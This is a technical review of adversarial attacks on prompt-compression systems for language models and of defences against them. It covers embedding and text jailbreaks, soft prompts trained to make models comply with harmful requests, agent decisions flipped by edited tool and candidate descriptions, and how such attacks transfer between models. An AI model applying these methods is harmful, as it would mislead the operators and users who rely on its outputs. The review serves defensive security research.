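ICAE allows a more direct check because its backend model has learned to restore a text from the memory slots. An operator can decode the slots and compare the result with the source. If an attacker has altered the slots to resemble those of a target text, the decoded version should resemble that target. The operator needs the slots, the backend model and a trustworthy copy of the source. If the source is itself a text that the attacker altered and published, the comparison can show only whether the slots match the altered version. AutoCompressors would need a separately trained decoder,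 because their training doesn't include restoring the text.

Restoring a 512-token passage takes 512 generation steps. A version that needs less computation feeds the slots and the source text to the backend model together and records the probability of each source token, which ICAE maximises in training. This takes one pass over 128 + 512 = 640 positions, compared with 512 for the uncompressed text alone. ICAE saves 384 positions each time the model processes the slots instead of the text, so the total saving exceeds the 640 positions used by the check only if the system uses the document at least twice. This does not count the computation for compression itself.

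An attacker could still overwrite the stored slots after the check. A cryptographic checksum would detect this with almost no overhead, but it cannot detect an attack made before the compressor wrote the slots.

Compression loses information even without an attack, which limits how strictly a check can compare decoded text with the original. Łajewska and colleagues decoded clean xRAG vectors and compared the results with the originals using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning and gives 1 for identical texts. The average was 0.66, with 0.57 for single sentences and 0.72 for five-sentence passages. xRAG loses most names and numbers, so a check that required all of them to match would flag nearly every clean document. Comparing only the general topic would let most clean documents pass, but it would also miss an attacker's change to a price or a date.

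ICAE should cause fewer false alarms on ordinary passages at a compression ratio of 4. But it cannot restore random tokens, so serial numbers and passwords could set off the check in a clean document.

Vectors that pass the check could still be unsafe, since Tarasov and colleagues' vectors restored their passages perfectly but disrupted other tasks. An attacker could also produce such vectors deliberately by adding accurate restoration to the objective, much as CIRA preserves the uncompressed model's answers.

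### Comparing answers with and without compression

An operator can also ask the same question twice, once with the full text and once with the compressed version, and raise an alarm if the answers differ. Li and colleagues used such paired runs to define the compression-specific failure rate, but they knew the right answers, which an operator usually does not. The check needs only the source text and the two answers, not activations or gradients. It suits attacks like CIRA and FATA, which leave the uncompressed answer intact, but misses any attack that produces the same wrong answer both times.

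This check requires running the uncompressed prompt as well. In Łajewska and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, the average prompt had 1,515 words in full and 65 words with xRAG. Running both takes 1,580 words, so an operator who checked every question would be better off without compression. Checking one question in ten would bring the average to about 217 words and keep 90% of the saving, but a single attacked question would have a 90% chance of going unchecked.

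False alarms are a bigger problem. The two answers must differ whenever one is right and the other is wrong, so the false-alarm rate on clean text is at least as large as the drop in accuracy. On HotpotQA, xRAG reduced accuracy from 66.4% to 29.7%, so at least 36.7% of clean questions would raise an alarm. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 69.1%, so the minimum is 8.2%.

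Yan and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for attacked inputs. With the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B, strong compression reduced accuracy from 89.6% to 65.1% on clean images and from 88.9% to 48.5% on images altered by an adapted version of FATA. The comparison would therefore flag at least 24% of the clean images and at least 40% of the attacked ones. Because these are minimums, the gap between the true rates could be smaller or larger.

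The check looks more promising for ICAE than for AutoCompressors. If the backend model answered every question in the SoftCom experiments correctly from the clean full text, the comparison would flag 16% of the clean ICAE passages and 86% of those attacked by token editing, so an alarm would be about five times as likely under attack. For AutoCompressors, it would flag 37% and 98%, a ratio of less than three. These estimates apply only if the attacker changed the embeddings but not the words, because otherwise the operator has no clean text for the second run.

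### Latent Instruction Representation Alignment

A developer can also train a model so that altered embeddings affect it less. The attacks behind this line of work go back to *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn et al., 2024).

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, proposed a method known as LIRA. It uses pairs of instructions: a harmful request b that the model refuses, and a version m of the same request with an addition that bypasses the model's safety training. With r as the refusal, LIRA minimises the average of

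L = KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r))

where f₀ gives the original model's output probabilities and f those of the model in training. The loss falls as the model responds to m the way it used to respond to b. A second loss preserves its behaviour on harmless requests. During training, LIRA blocks the gradients that would mainly change how the model words its reply, so the changes fall on how the model represents the instruction.

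An adversarial version, AdLIRA, alternates between attack and defence. It trains the first third of the model's layers to find new internal representations that bring back the harmful replies, then trains the middle third to neutralise them.

Easley and Farquhar tested both versions against an attacker who uses gradients to adjust the embeddings of a harmful request. The table gives the attack success rates for both versions and for circuit breakers, an earlier method that disrupts the internal representations of harmful requests.

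| Defence | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 28.1% |

AdLIRA did not make either model refuse harmless requests, and it changed their scores on a general knowledge test by −0.2 and +2.2 points. But Easley and Farquhar weakened the embedding attacks in their tests by making the search ignore very small gradients. Without that restriction, they write, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed" against every method they tried. AdLIRA worked much better against PEZ, an attack that rounds its vectors to real tokens. It cut PEZ's success rate against Gemma from 57.1% with standard safety training to 1.5%. Someone who can only publish text is similarly limited to real tokens.

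Easley and Farquhar restricted the gradients because a limit on distance would have achieved little. When they compared successful, unrestricted attacks with the original embeddings, the ratio of the lengths and the cosine were both very close to 1. A check for input embeddings of unusual length or direction would therefore miss such attacks unless its threshold were extremely tight. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 are 14% of that length apart, so even a high cosine allows a larger change than it suggests.

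Input embeddings that are supposed to represent text should exactly match rows in the look-up table, so any difference beyond numerical rounding is suspicious. Compressed vectors have no such table, but an operator with the clean source can compress it again and compare the results. SoftCom apparently changed the compressed vectors far more than the inputs, so a distance check after compression might catch attacks that the same check would miss before compression. It is unknown whether this check would catch a version of SoftCom designed to change the compressed vectors less.

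### Continuous adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data along with the responses the model should have given. Finding attacks made of real tokens is slow, so continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the embeddings instead. For each harmful prompt x, it searches for the perturbation δ* that makes a harmful reply y most likely, while keeping the change to each embedding within a radius ε. It then trains the model to prefer a safe reply ỹ by minimising

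L = −α log [p(ỹ | E(x) + δ*) / p(y | E(x) + δ*)] − log p(y′ | x′)

E(x) stands for the prompt's embeddings, and α sets the weight of the adversarial part. The last term trains the model on an ordinary prompt x′ and its answer y′ to keep the model useful.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, asked why training on altered embeddings should protect a model against attacks made of text. They studied a simplified transformer that learns to predict numbers from N examples in its prompt, and they proved an upper bound on its error when an attacker changes M of those examples by up to ρ each:

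R ≤ O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. O(·) leaves out constant factors. If the singular values stay the same, training with a larger radius ε lowers the bound. This supports the method but does not prove that the error falls, because the error may be well below the bound and changing ε may also change the singular values.

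The bound is also lower when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values, β Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is their mean, and named the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models against six text jailbreaks. The table shows the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based text attack. It also shows usefulness, measured by how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

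| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Usefulness, original | Usefulness, CAT | Usefulness, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
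| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Both methods made GCG much less successful, but they also made every model less useful. ER-CAT balanced robustness and usefulness better than CAT on Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, ER-CAT scored 16 points lower than CAT on usefulness and one point better against GCG, and another attack, BEAST, succeeded twice as often.

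It is also uncertain how much the new penalty contributed. Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial part of the loss only a fifth as heavily in ER-CAT as in CAT, which could itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral remained more useful. When they varied the penalty's weight on two models, the results changed without a clear pattern. Training was at least quick, taking between 8 and 18 minutes per model.

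All six attacks consisted of text, so the experiments do not show whether ER-CAT protects against someone who can alter embeddings. The experiments also measured harmful replies, whereas SoftCom makes a model give a wrong answer to a harmless question. Neither ER-CAT nor LIRA has results for a system with a compressor. Either would require retraining ICAE's compressor, as StruQ and SecAlign would. ICAE's backend model in the SoftCom experiments was Mistral-7B, a version of which lost the most usefulness in Fu and Wang's tests.

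A developer could instead leave the backend model unchanged and train only the compressor f to withstand perturbations:

minimise over f: E[max_{‖δ‖≤ε} −log p(y | f(E₀ + δ), q)]

Here E₀ is the embeddings of a clean passage, q is a question and y is the right answer. The search for δ would take most of the computing time. SoftCom took 11 seconds to run 100 rounds on ICAE, so attacking each of ICAE's 240,000 second-stage training examples once would take about 31 days on the same processor. With ten rounds per example, it would take about three days.

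The radius ε would have to be chosen carefully. If it were large enough to reach another word's embedding, the compressor would learn to treat the two words as the same, and it might confuse "Monday" with "Tuesday" in a clean document. With a smaller radius, training would never include a swap of one real token for another. Protection against edited text would then depend on the training's effect carrying over from embeddings to words, as Fu and Wang observed for jailbreaks.

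## Whether an attack on one model works on another

Attackers who cannot inspect the target system need an attack developed on one model to work on another. Liu and colleagues did not test this for SoftCom. They attacked the same compressor whose gradients SoftCom had used, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports results for a different compressor or backend model. Experiments on uncompressed models suggest that altered vectors seldom work on an independently developed model, but altered text and images sometimes do.

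### What can change between preparation and use

A question that the attacker did not expect should have little effect on SoftCom, because its main objective compares compressed vectors without using the question, and ICAE compresses a passage before the backend model reads the question. One altered passage might therefore spoil the answers to many questions, although the published success rates do not measure how many.

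The operator may also use a different backend model. A soft compressor works with only one model, so moving an attack to a new backend model usually means moving it to a new compressor too.

Different compressors can share a backend model. Two teams could each train an ICAE compressor for the same frozen copy of Mistral-7B, and the memory slots from both would have to suit that model. An attacker who overwrites stored slots would not need to know which compressor the operator uses, but one who alters the input embeddings would, because the two compressors may respond differently to the same change.

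Transfer also depends on whether the attacker reuses text or vectors. Every language model converts text into its own embeddings, so the same string is a valid input to any of them, even if their tokenizers split it differently. A vector skips this step and is meaningful only to the model trained to use it. ICAE on Mistral-7B and AutoCompressors on Llama-2-7B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so Llama-2-7B would accept a memory slot made for Mistral-7B without an error, but it was never trained to use one.

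Even clean slots would probably lead to wrong answers if they came from a compressor that was not trained for the target model, so a high error rate would not show that the attack had transferred. To test transfer, an experimenter would have to insert both clean and attacked slots from that compressor and compare the error rates.

### Two networks with the same answers and different vectors

A proof published in October 2025 shows why adversarial vectors are harder to transfer between models than adversarial text. In a simple example of the main idea, two networks each represent a text by two numbers. Network A uses the first number as its score, and network B uses the second. B always stores A's numbers in reverse order, so both networks give the same score for every text. If A computes (3, 1) for a text, B computes (1, 3), and both give a score of 3.

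If an attacker rewrites the text so that A computes (−2, 1), then B computes (1, −2), and both scores fall to −2. If the attacker instead leaves the text alone and subtracts 5 from the first number inside each network, A's score falls to −2 but B's remains 3.

The proof extends this to networks of any size. Network A computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where x is the input, φ(x) is its internal representation, a list of H numbers, and w holds the weights that turn the representation into a score. Network B uses the same representation after a rotation or reflection, which changes directions but preserves lengths and angles. With Q as the matrix of that rotation, B has

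φ_B(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w_B = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel out in B's score:

w_B · φ_B(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

A and B agree on every input, so any change to x affects both equally, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly. Adding a vector δ to the representation instead changes A's score by w · δ and B's score by w_B · δ = w · Qδ. These changes usually differ because Q turns δ away from the direction that A responds to.

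Suppose the attacker may add a vector of length ε at most. The best choice against A points in the direction of w and changes the score by ε‖w‖. The share of this effect that carries over to B is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

This transfer ratio is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. It is 1 if the rotation leaves w unchanged, 0 if the two are perpendicular, and negative if the perturbation moves B's score in the opposite direction from the one intended.

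The proof then treats Q as random, with every rotation equally likely, so the rotated copy of w points in a random direction. Positive and negative values of R are equally likely and average out to zero. The expected size of R, ignoring its sign, is

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, the embedding size of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, this gives √(2/(π × 4096)) ≈ 0.012. The average size of the effect on the second network is therefore about 1.2% of the original, and in half of all cases the effect works against the attacker.

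Large values of R are extremely rare. The probability that at least a share t of the effect carries over in either direction is at most

2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With H = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the bound is below three in a billion. An attacker could compensate for the small average by making the perturbation about 80 times as long, but this would not correct its direction.

### What the random rotation leaves out

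Real language models do not compute exactly the same function, and their representations may differ by more than a rotation. The paper containing the proof acknowledges this and mentions different starting weights and different orders of training data as cases a fuller theory would have to cover. In the paper's simple network, the perturbation also enters just before the final score, whereas a soft prompt enters at the start and passes through dozens of layers, each of which can strengthen, weaken or redirect its effect.

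The most important assumption is that all rotations are equally likely. This is a reasonable starting point when an attacker knows nothing about the two models, but many models are modified copies of the same original. For these, Q may be close to the identity matrix and R close to 1.

The proof also measures a push in one chosen direction, which suits an attack that must produce a particular answer, such as SoftCom's promotion attack. In question answering, any wrong answer is enough for SoftCom to succeed. A vector that has lost its intended effect on a new model may still cause wrong answers, much as random noise would.

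### Soft prompts on eight language models

The same researchers tested the idea on real language models. They trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Training adjusted the vectors to make the harmful replies to one set of requests more probable. The researchers then tested the result on requests not used in training, so a single soft prompt had to work on new requests as well as new models.

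A model accepts only vectors that match its embedding length, so the researchers sorted eight models into three groups, with embeddings of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers. The middle group contained Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained soft prompts on one model, applied them to the others in its group, and repeated the procedure five times with different random starting points. GPT-4.1-mini rated how harmful and helpful each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5.

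The soft prompts were almost always ineffective on models other than the one they were trained on, whether they affected that model strongly or only a little. The researchers warn that the unstable training limits their conclusions, since a soft prompt that barely works on its own model is a poor test of transfer. The soft prompts that strongly affected their own model are better evidence that these attacks rarely transfer.

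Text attacks did much better in a related experiment on 16 vision-language models, which the researchers used without images. They used GCG, the gradient-based search for text strings, to find a suffix that worked on two of the models, then tried it on the other 14. In three runs, the success rate on those models ranged from 0 to 100%, even for a single suffix. The suffixes tended to transfer better to models built on the same family of language models, while the choice of image encoder made little or no difference. An attacker could expect such a suffix to work on some unknown models but could not predict which ones.

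Text attacks also depend on how a model represents its input, so in practice text and vectors differ only in degree. A study of 20 language models presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, found that text jailbreaks transfer more readily between models with similar representations of harmless prompts. In the proof, a change to the text transfers perfectly only because the two networks give the same answer to every input. ICAE and AutoCompressors are far from meeting this condition, since they differ in base model, training and compression ratio, and AutoCompressors made far more errors on clean questions. Even a text version of SoftCom that worked on one might fail on the other.

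### Models with a common origin

Altered vectors transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets for up to 800 steps each, saving a copy every 200 steps. With the original, this gave them 13 models. Soft prompts trained on one of these models consistently worked on others, including models fine-tuned on different data, and many were as successful there as on the model they were trained on.

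To find out why, they compared how pairs of models represent the same 100 texts. They used the average cosine between the two models' vectors for each text, and centered kernel alignment (CKA).

| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same original | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, although their vectors pointed in unrelated directions. This is possible because CKA calculates how similar the texts' vectors are to each other within each model, and then compares the two sets of similarities. If the rows of a matrix A are one model's vectors, these similarities are the entries of AAᵀ. Rotating all the vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q gives AQ, and the similarities stay the same because AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. CKA would therefore be 1 for the two networks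 in the proof, even though vector attacks fail between them. The average cosine is more useful than CKA for predicting whether vectors will transfer unchanged.

Models used in soft compression often share an origin, because many operators fine-tune a public model and ICAE's compressor is a modified copy of its backend model. Perturbations built on one ICAE compressor might therefore work on another that started from the same model, but this has not been tested in any published experiment. Training a compressor may also change a model more than 800 steps of fine-tuning do, and the fine-tuned copies already differed slightly more from the original when they were trained on different data.

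The researchers also suggest a possible defence based on the proof. An operator could secretly rearrange a model's internal numbers, as in network B, without changing its answers to text, so that vectors built for the public version no longer work on it. In a soft compression system, the operator would have to rearrange the compressor's output and the backend model's input in the same way. This might stop someone who has only the public model from preparing hostile memory slots. It would not stop an attack made of text, because the rearranged model would still respond to text as before.

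### Translating vectors between models

An attacker who knows the rotation can undo the protection it gives. In the proof's notation, replacing δ with Q⁻¹δ changes B's score by

w_B · Q⁻¹δ = w · QQ⁻¹δ = w · δ

which is the full effect on A. The attacker could estimate the rotation by collecting the two models' vectors for the same texts and looking for a matrix M that turns one set into the other:

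minimise over M: Σᵢ ‖M aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the vectors for text i in the first and second model. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, M has about 16.8 million entries, and the attacker would need at least 4,096 sufficiently different texts to determine them all. A single matrix may not relate two real models, in which case a small neural network could replace M. The network could also connect models whose vectors have different lengths.

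Learned translations of this kind work for harmless vectors. In the early 2020s, researchers studying soft prompt tuning trained projections to translate task prompts from one language model to another, and the translated prompts worked on tasks similar to those used to train the projection. xRAG's projector relies on the same principle.

A translated attack may not work on the target model. A projection trained on ordinary vectors preserves the differences that matter for ordinary texts, and an adversarial perturbation may lie in directions in which those vectors rarely vary. The attacker also needs vectors from the target model to train the projection. An attacker who can read them from the model's weights could usually calculate gradients and attack the target directly. In that case, translation would save computing time, but the attacker would still need access to the target model.

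### HardCom across six backend models

*CompressionAttack* tests SoftCom on two fixed pairs of compressor and backend model. The paper's introduction credits SoftCom with "strong generalization" across backend models and gives average success rates of 0.80 and 0.62, but those averages are for HardCom, the attack on hard compressors, according to both the tables and the paper's own summary of the experiment.

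Liu and colleagues ran HardCom's edited texts through two hard compressors and gave the compressed texts to six backend models. The table shows the attack's average success rate on each model, across both compressors and all variants.

| Backend model | Promotion | Degradation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
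| Llama-3-70B | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

HardCom worked on every model, but its success rate on question answering varied widely. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models resist the attack better, and they say the success rate was below 0.5 for Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B. However, their table lists 0.66 for Llama-3-70B, and only the two Qwen3 models are below 0.5.

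Size alone explains little of the pattern. Llama-3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, but its rate is only 0.02 lower. Qwen3-14B is much smaller than Llama-3-70B, yet its rate is 0.21 lower than the larger model's. The Qwen3 models are newer and come from a different developer, so they may differ in many ways that affect the result, such as having learned more of the answers in training. The questions are about Wikipedia passages, and a model that learned a fact in training can answer correctly even after the compressor has deleted it. This may protect the model when the facts are famous, but it would help little with a private document or a new product description.

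The models are also harder to compare because they make some errors even without an attack. Liu and colleagues report this baseline error rate only for the 8B Llama model, where it averaged 0.15. HardCom raised that model's error rate by about 0.53. If Qwen3-32B had a similar baseline, HardCom raised its error rate by about 0.25. A more capable model might make fewer errors without an attack, so HardCom's effect on Qwen3-32B could be larger than this estimate.

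Degradation rates barely differ between models. The variant that rewrites adjectives and adverbs reached 0.98 on all six models with both compressors. As with SoftCom, promotion is the better test, because random choices would also produce a high degradation rate. Promotion rates fell from 0.79 on Llama-2-7B to 0.53 on Qwen3-32B, still well above the 0.20 expected from random choice.

We can infer little about SoftCom from these results because HardCom does not need to transfer between backend models. It never uses the backend model to choose its edits, and every model receives the same compressed words. HardCom does depend on transfer at an earlier step, because it scores words with a surrogate model instead of the compressor. The averages in product recommendation were almost the same for the two compressors, at 0.80 for Selective Context and 0.81 for LLMLingua. In question answering they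 were 0.66 and 0.57.

A comparable experiment with SoftCom would need soft compressors for several backend models. The experimenter would build the attack on one compressor, convert it to text, and run that text through the others. Sending the altered embeddings directly to a second compressor would be informative only if both used the same embedding table.

### Images as a shared input

Researchers have tested whether attacks on compressed image tokens transfer between models, but have not done the same for soft prompts. Like text, the same image file can be given to any vision-language model, which turns it into vectors with its own encoder. An attacker can therefore prepare an image on one model and submit it to another without translating any vectors.

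Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack on token rankings into T-CAA, a version for an attacker who knows neither the target model nor its compressor. Models differ in which parts of an image they treat as unimportant, so T-CAA adds a border with no useful content around the image. It then optimises one pattern to raise the border in the ranking and a weaker pattern to lower the original image. The optimisation covers layers 1 to 11 of the substitute's language model because the attacker does not know where the target compresses its tokens.

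The table compares T-CAA with the white-box attack on questions about objects in images. In both cases, the compressor worked at the second layer and kept 20% of the image tokens. Each figure is a compression sensitivity gap, which is the share of accuracy that remains after the attack without compression minus the share that remains with compression.

| Target | Substitute | Gap with T-CAA | Gap with white-box attack |
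|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | LLaVA | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | 39.4% | 84.1% |
| LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | 39.4% | 53.0% |

T-CAA had a substantial effect on all three targets, though a smaller one than a direct attack. The gap averaged 29.97% across all compression settings in the transfer experiment. The white-box average of 47.61% comes from different settings, so the difference between the two averages does not measure how much the attack weakens in transfer.

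The effect was larger when the compressor kept fewer tokens. With compression at the second layer, the gap was 48% to 52% when the compressor kept 10% of the tokens and 17% to 22% when it kept 30%. The border made up about 30% of the enlarged image, so it could account for all the kept tokens only under strong compression.

T-CAA also needed far more freedom than the white-box attack. It could set the border's pixels to any value, while the white-box attack could change each pixel by at most 32 of 255 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues argue that the border resembles a natural margin, but anyone comparing the image with the original would immediately see the added frame. The same difference weakens their comparison with two attacks that repeatedly query the target and adjust the image. Those attacks produced gaps of at most 10% after 600 queries, but they had to stay within the 32-level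 limit.

Changing the compressor's scoring rule made less difference than changing the number of tokens. Some compressors rank image tokens by the attention they receive from the last word of the question, and others use several words. Zhang and colleagues built T-CAA for the first rule and tested it on both. The gap was smaller under the second rule in four of six comparisons and larger in the other two, and it never changed by more than about eight percentage points.

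Li et al. and Yan et al. reused each altered image with four compressors, so they tested transfer between compressors but not between models. FastV, one of the compressors in the CIRA study, ranks tokens by attention inside the language model, which CIRA cannot access. CIRA still caused compression-specific failures in about 16% of eligible cases with FastV, close to the 18% with VisionZip, which ranks tokens by the encoder's attention.

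CIRA also worked when the attacker guessed the compression ratio wrong. When Li and colleagues optimised it for compressors that keep between 32 and 64 tokens, it caused failures in 8.9% of cases with a compressor that kept 192, compared with 7.6% for the version optimised for the full range from 32 to 192. They also tested CIRA on Qwen3-VL and InternVL, but prepared new images with each model's own encoder, so those results show that the method works on other models without showing that the images transfer.

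FATA, the attack by Yan and colleagues, transferred better to some compressors than to others. When the compressors kept 192 tokens, it lowered accuracy on questions about text in images by 5 to 7 percentage points with three of them and by 24 points with PruMerge. Averages over several compressors can hide such differences.

An attack on one model may not work on another, even if both accept the same input format. Earlier researchers who tried to make image jailbreaks that work on many vision-language models saw little or no transfer, even after optimising an image on eight models at once. The paper with the rotation proof attributes this to the projector, the component that converts the encoder's output into vectors for the language model. After this step, no two of the models compared had similar vectors for the same image. When the researchers skipped the projector and optimised its output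 vectors directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer to other models.

The attacks also have different aims, which may explain why T-CAA succeeded where image jailbreaks failed. A jailbreak has to make the model carry out a request it would normally refuse. T-CAA only has to displace useful tokens, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

Among soft compressors, xRAG comes closest to this arrangement, because several xRAG systems with different backend models could use the same stored document vectors, each through its own projector. Altering a stored vector would change the input to all of them. The image jailbreaks suggest that different projectors could prevent a precise attack from transferring, while T-CAA suggests that simple disruption might still transfer. An experimenter could test this by training projectors for two backend models, optimising an altered document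 vector against one, and measuring the errors it causes in the other.

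## Evidence from systems in use

LinkedIn has used soft prompt compression in its job search since at least December 2025, but no one appears to have published an attack on that system or any other product that uses the technique. Liu and colleagues demonstrated attacks in popular agent software, though only with a hard compressor.

### Three demonstrations with LLMLingua

Liu and colleagues tried HardCom, their attack on hard compressors, in three scenarios. LLMLingua compressed the prompt in all three, so none of them tests soft compression. The paper gives one worked example per scenario and no success rates.

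| Scenario | Agent | Where the compressor came from | Backend model | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of a software tool | Cursor | The researchers attached it as an external service | GPT-5 | From a Google vision model to a Facebook one |
| Choice of a software tool | Cline | The LangChain framework, by the researchers' account | GPT-5 | Same example as for Cursor |
| Election | Agent built with Ollama | Part of Ollama, by the researchers' account | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | From Kamala Harris to Donald Trump |
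| Stock purchase | Agent built with Ollama | Part of Ollama, by the researchers' account | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | From Apple to Nvidia |

By default, the coding agents Cursor and Cline put the descriptions of all available tools into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request. In one example, a user asks for code that detects pedestrians in images. After an attacker makes five small edits to the description of the Google model, such as changing "classification" to "classifict", GPT-5 picks the Facebook model instead. The researchers added LLMLingua to Cursor themselves, so the result does not reveal a weakness in Cursor as sold.

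In the election example, the user supplies profiles of five candidates and asks which is best. Six edits to Harris's profile, including "Democrt" for "Democratic" and "sttenging" for "strengthening", cause the compressor to drop some of her main attributes. The system prompt instructs DeepSeek to rely only on the supplied text. Without that instruction, the model could fill the gaps with information about the candidates from its training, so the attack might fail.

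In the stock example, one of the edits to Nvidia's description adds the word "best" before "Programming", which might have influenced DeepSeek's output even without compression.

A single changed answer is weak evidence. In the paper's larger experiment on product recommendation with LLMLingua, the success rate was 0.19 even without an attack, although that experiment used a smaller backend model. That experiment's 200 test inputs are much better evidence that HardCom works. The demonstrations mainly show that HardCom's edits fit into the kinds of text that agents read.

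### Soft compression at LinkedIn

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *MixLM*, describe how LinkedIn ranks job postings. A language model called the ranker reads the user's query together with one posting and estimates the probability that the posting is relevant. Postings have a median length of about 900 tokens, which makes this slow. A second language model, the encoder, therefore reads each posting in advance, and LinkedIn stores the encoder's output at the last token as a single vector. When a search comes in, the ranker computes

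p = f([h_query; h_posting; h_end])

Here h_query holds the embeddings of the instructions and the query, h_posting is the stored vector, and h_end is the embedding of an end marker. The stored vector replaces token embeddings, so this is soft prompt compression, with a ratio of about 900.

| What the ranker reads | Postings scored per second on one processor | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 290 | 0.943 |
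| Text summary, with a smaller ranker | 2,200 | 0.922 |
| One vector | 22,000 | 0.924 |

The quality measure, NDCG@10, compares the order of the top ten results with the ideal order and has a maximum of 1. One vector worked about as well as a written summary and was ten times as fast. LinkedIn then extended the system to all traffic in its AI job search. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues confirm in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) that the system is in production. Its ranker normally scores the 250 best candidates from an earlier search stage.

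The ranker outputs only a probability, unlike the backend models in the SoftCom experiments, so an attack could move a posting up or down the list but could not make the ranker write anything. LinkedIn also trained the encoder and the ranker together, whereas ICAE leaves the backend model frozen.

An employer controls the text of a posting and has a motive to promote it. To do this by manipulating the encoder's output, the employer would have to find ordinary text that shifts the vector in a useful direction, probably without access to the encoder's weights. LinkedIn built the encoder by further training a general text-embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters on 10.9 million examples. An attacker who obtained the original model could develop an attack on it and hope that it also worked on LinkedIn's encoder, but the further training may have changed the model too much for that. Neither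 LinkedIn paper reports a test with manipulated postings.

Only LinkedIn's own systems write the vectors, so replacing one directly would take an insider or an intruder with access to the cache. The ranking server uses the declared shape and data type to unpack and validate incoming vectors. An adversarial vector of the right size and type would presumably pass this validation.

LinkedIn could look for such vectors by comparing a posting's score from its vector with its score from the full text. Training already pushes these scores together, so a large difference would be suspicious. However, scoring the full text takes about 76 times as much computing, so checking 1% of all scores would add about 76% to the ranker's workload. Checking each posting once against a few typical queries would take far less computing, but it would miss a vector that someone replaced afterwards.

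### Stored vectors in other systems

Retrieval systems are another likely place for stored vectors. *No Mean Feat*, a 2025 paper on context compression, points out that the savings grow each time a model reuses a compressed document, as is likely in retrieval. Operators therefore have a reason to keep the vectors, which gives an attacker with access to the storage more time to change them.

According to *IterCOMP*, any update to the backend model requires retraining the soft prompts made for it. Compressing the original documents again after an update would also remove any vectors an attacker had inserted in place of the originals, but an attack in the documents' text would remain.

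Many soft compressors still exist mainly as research code. Xu and colleagues published the code for LatentPress, which compresses conversation histories, but the paper's Hugging Face page lists no models that use it.

### Servers that accept vectors from callers

If a commercial interface accepts only text, callers can influence any compressed vectors behind it only through the text they send. People who run open models on their own servers can also supply vectors directly, because several serving programs accept them.

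vLLM leaves this function off by default. Once an operator enables it, a caller can place vectors anywhere in a conversation, including inside the system message. In one of its two interfaces, the caller has to supply the embeddings of the whole formatted prompt, including the markers that separate the system's instructions from the user's words. StruQ's filter for imitations of such markers would have no text to search if they arrived as vectors.

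Other companies have built on the same function. AWS documents it for vLLM on its AI chips and suggests using it for vectors from a retrieval pipeline. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for NIM, its packaged model servers, describes a proxy that turns text into embeddings before forwarding them to the model. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a framework for running models across many machines, checks the encoding and size of incoming vectors and skips tokenisation. NVIDIA presents sending embeddings instead of text as a privacy feature, because the user's text need not reach the server.

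Such a server could stop altered embeddings by rejecting every vector that is missing from the model's look-up table, but this would also block genuine soft prompts. These pages show that callers can send compressed prompts to such servers but contain no figures for how many do.

### Security notices

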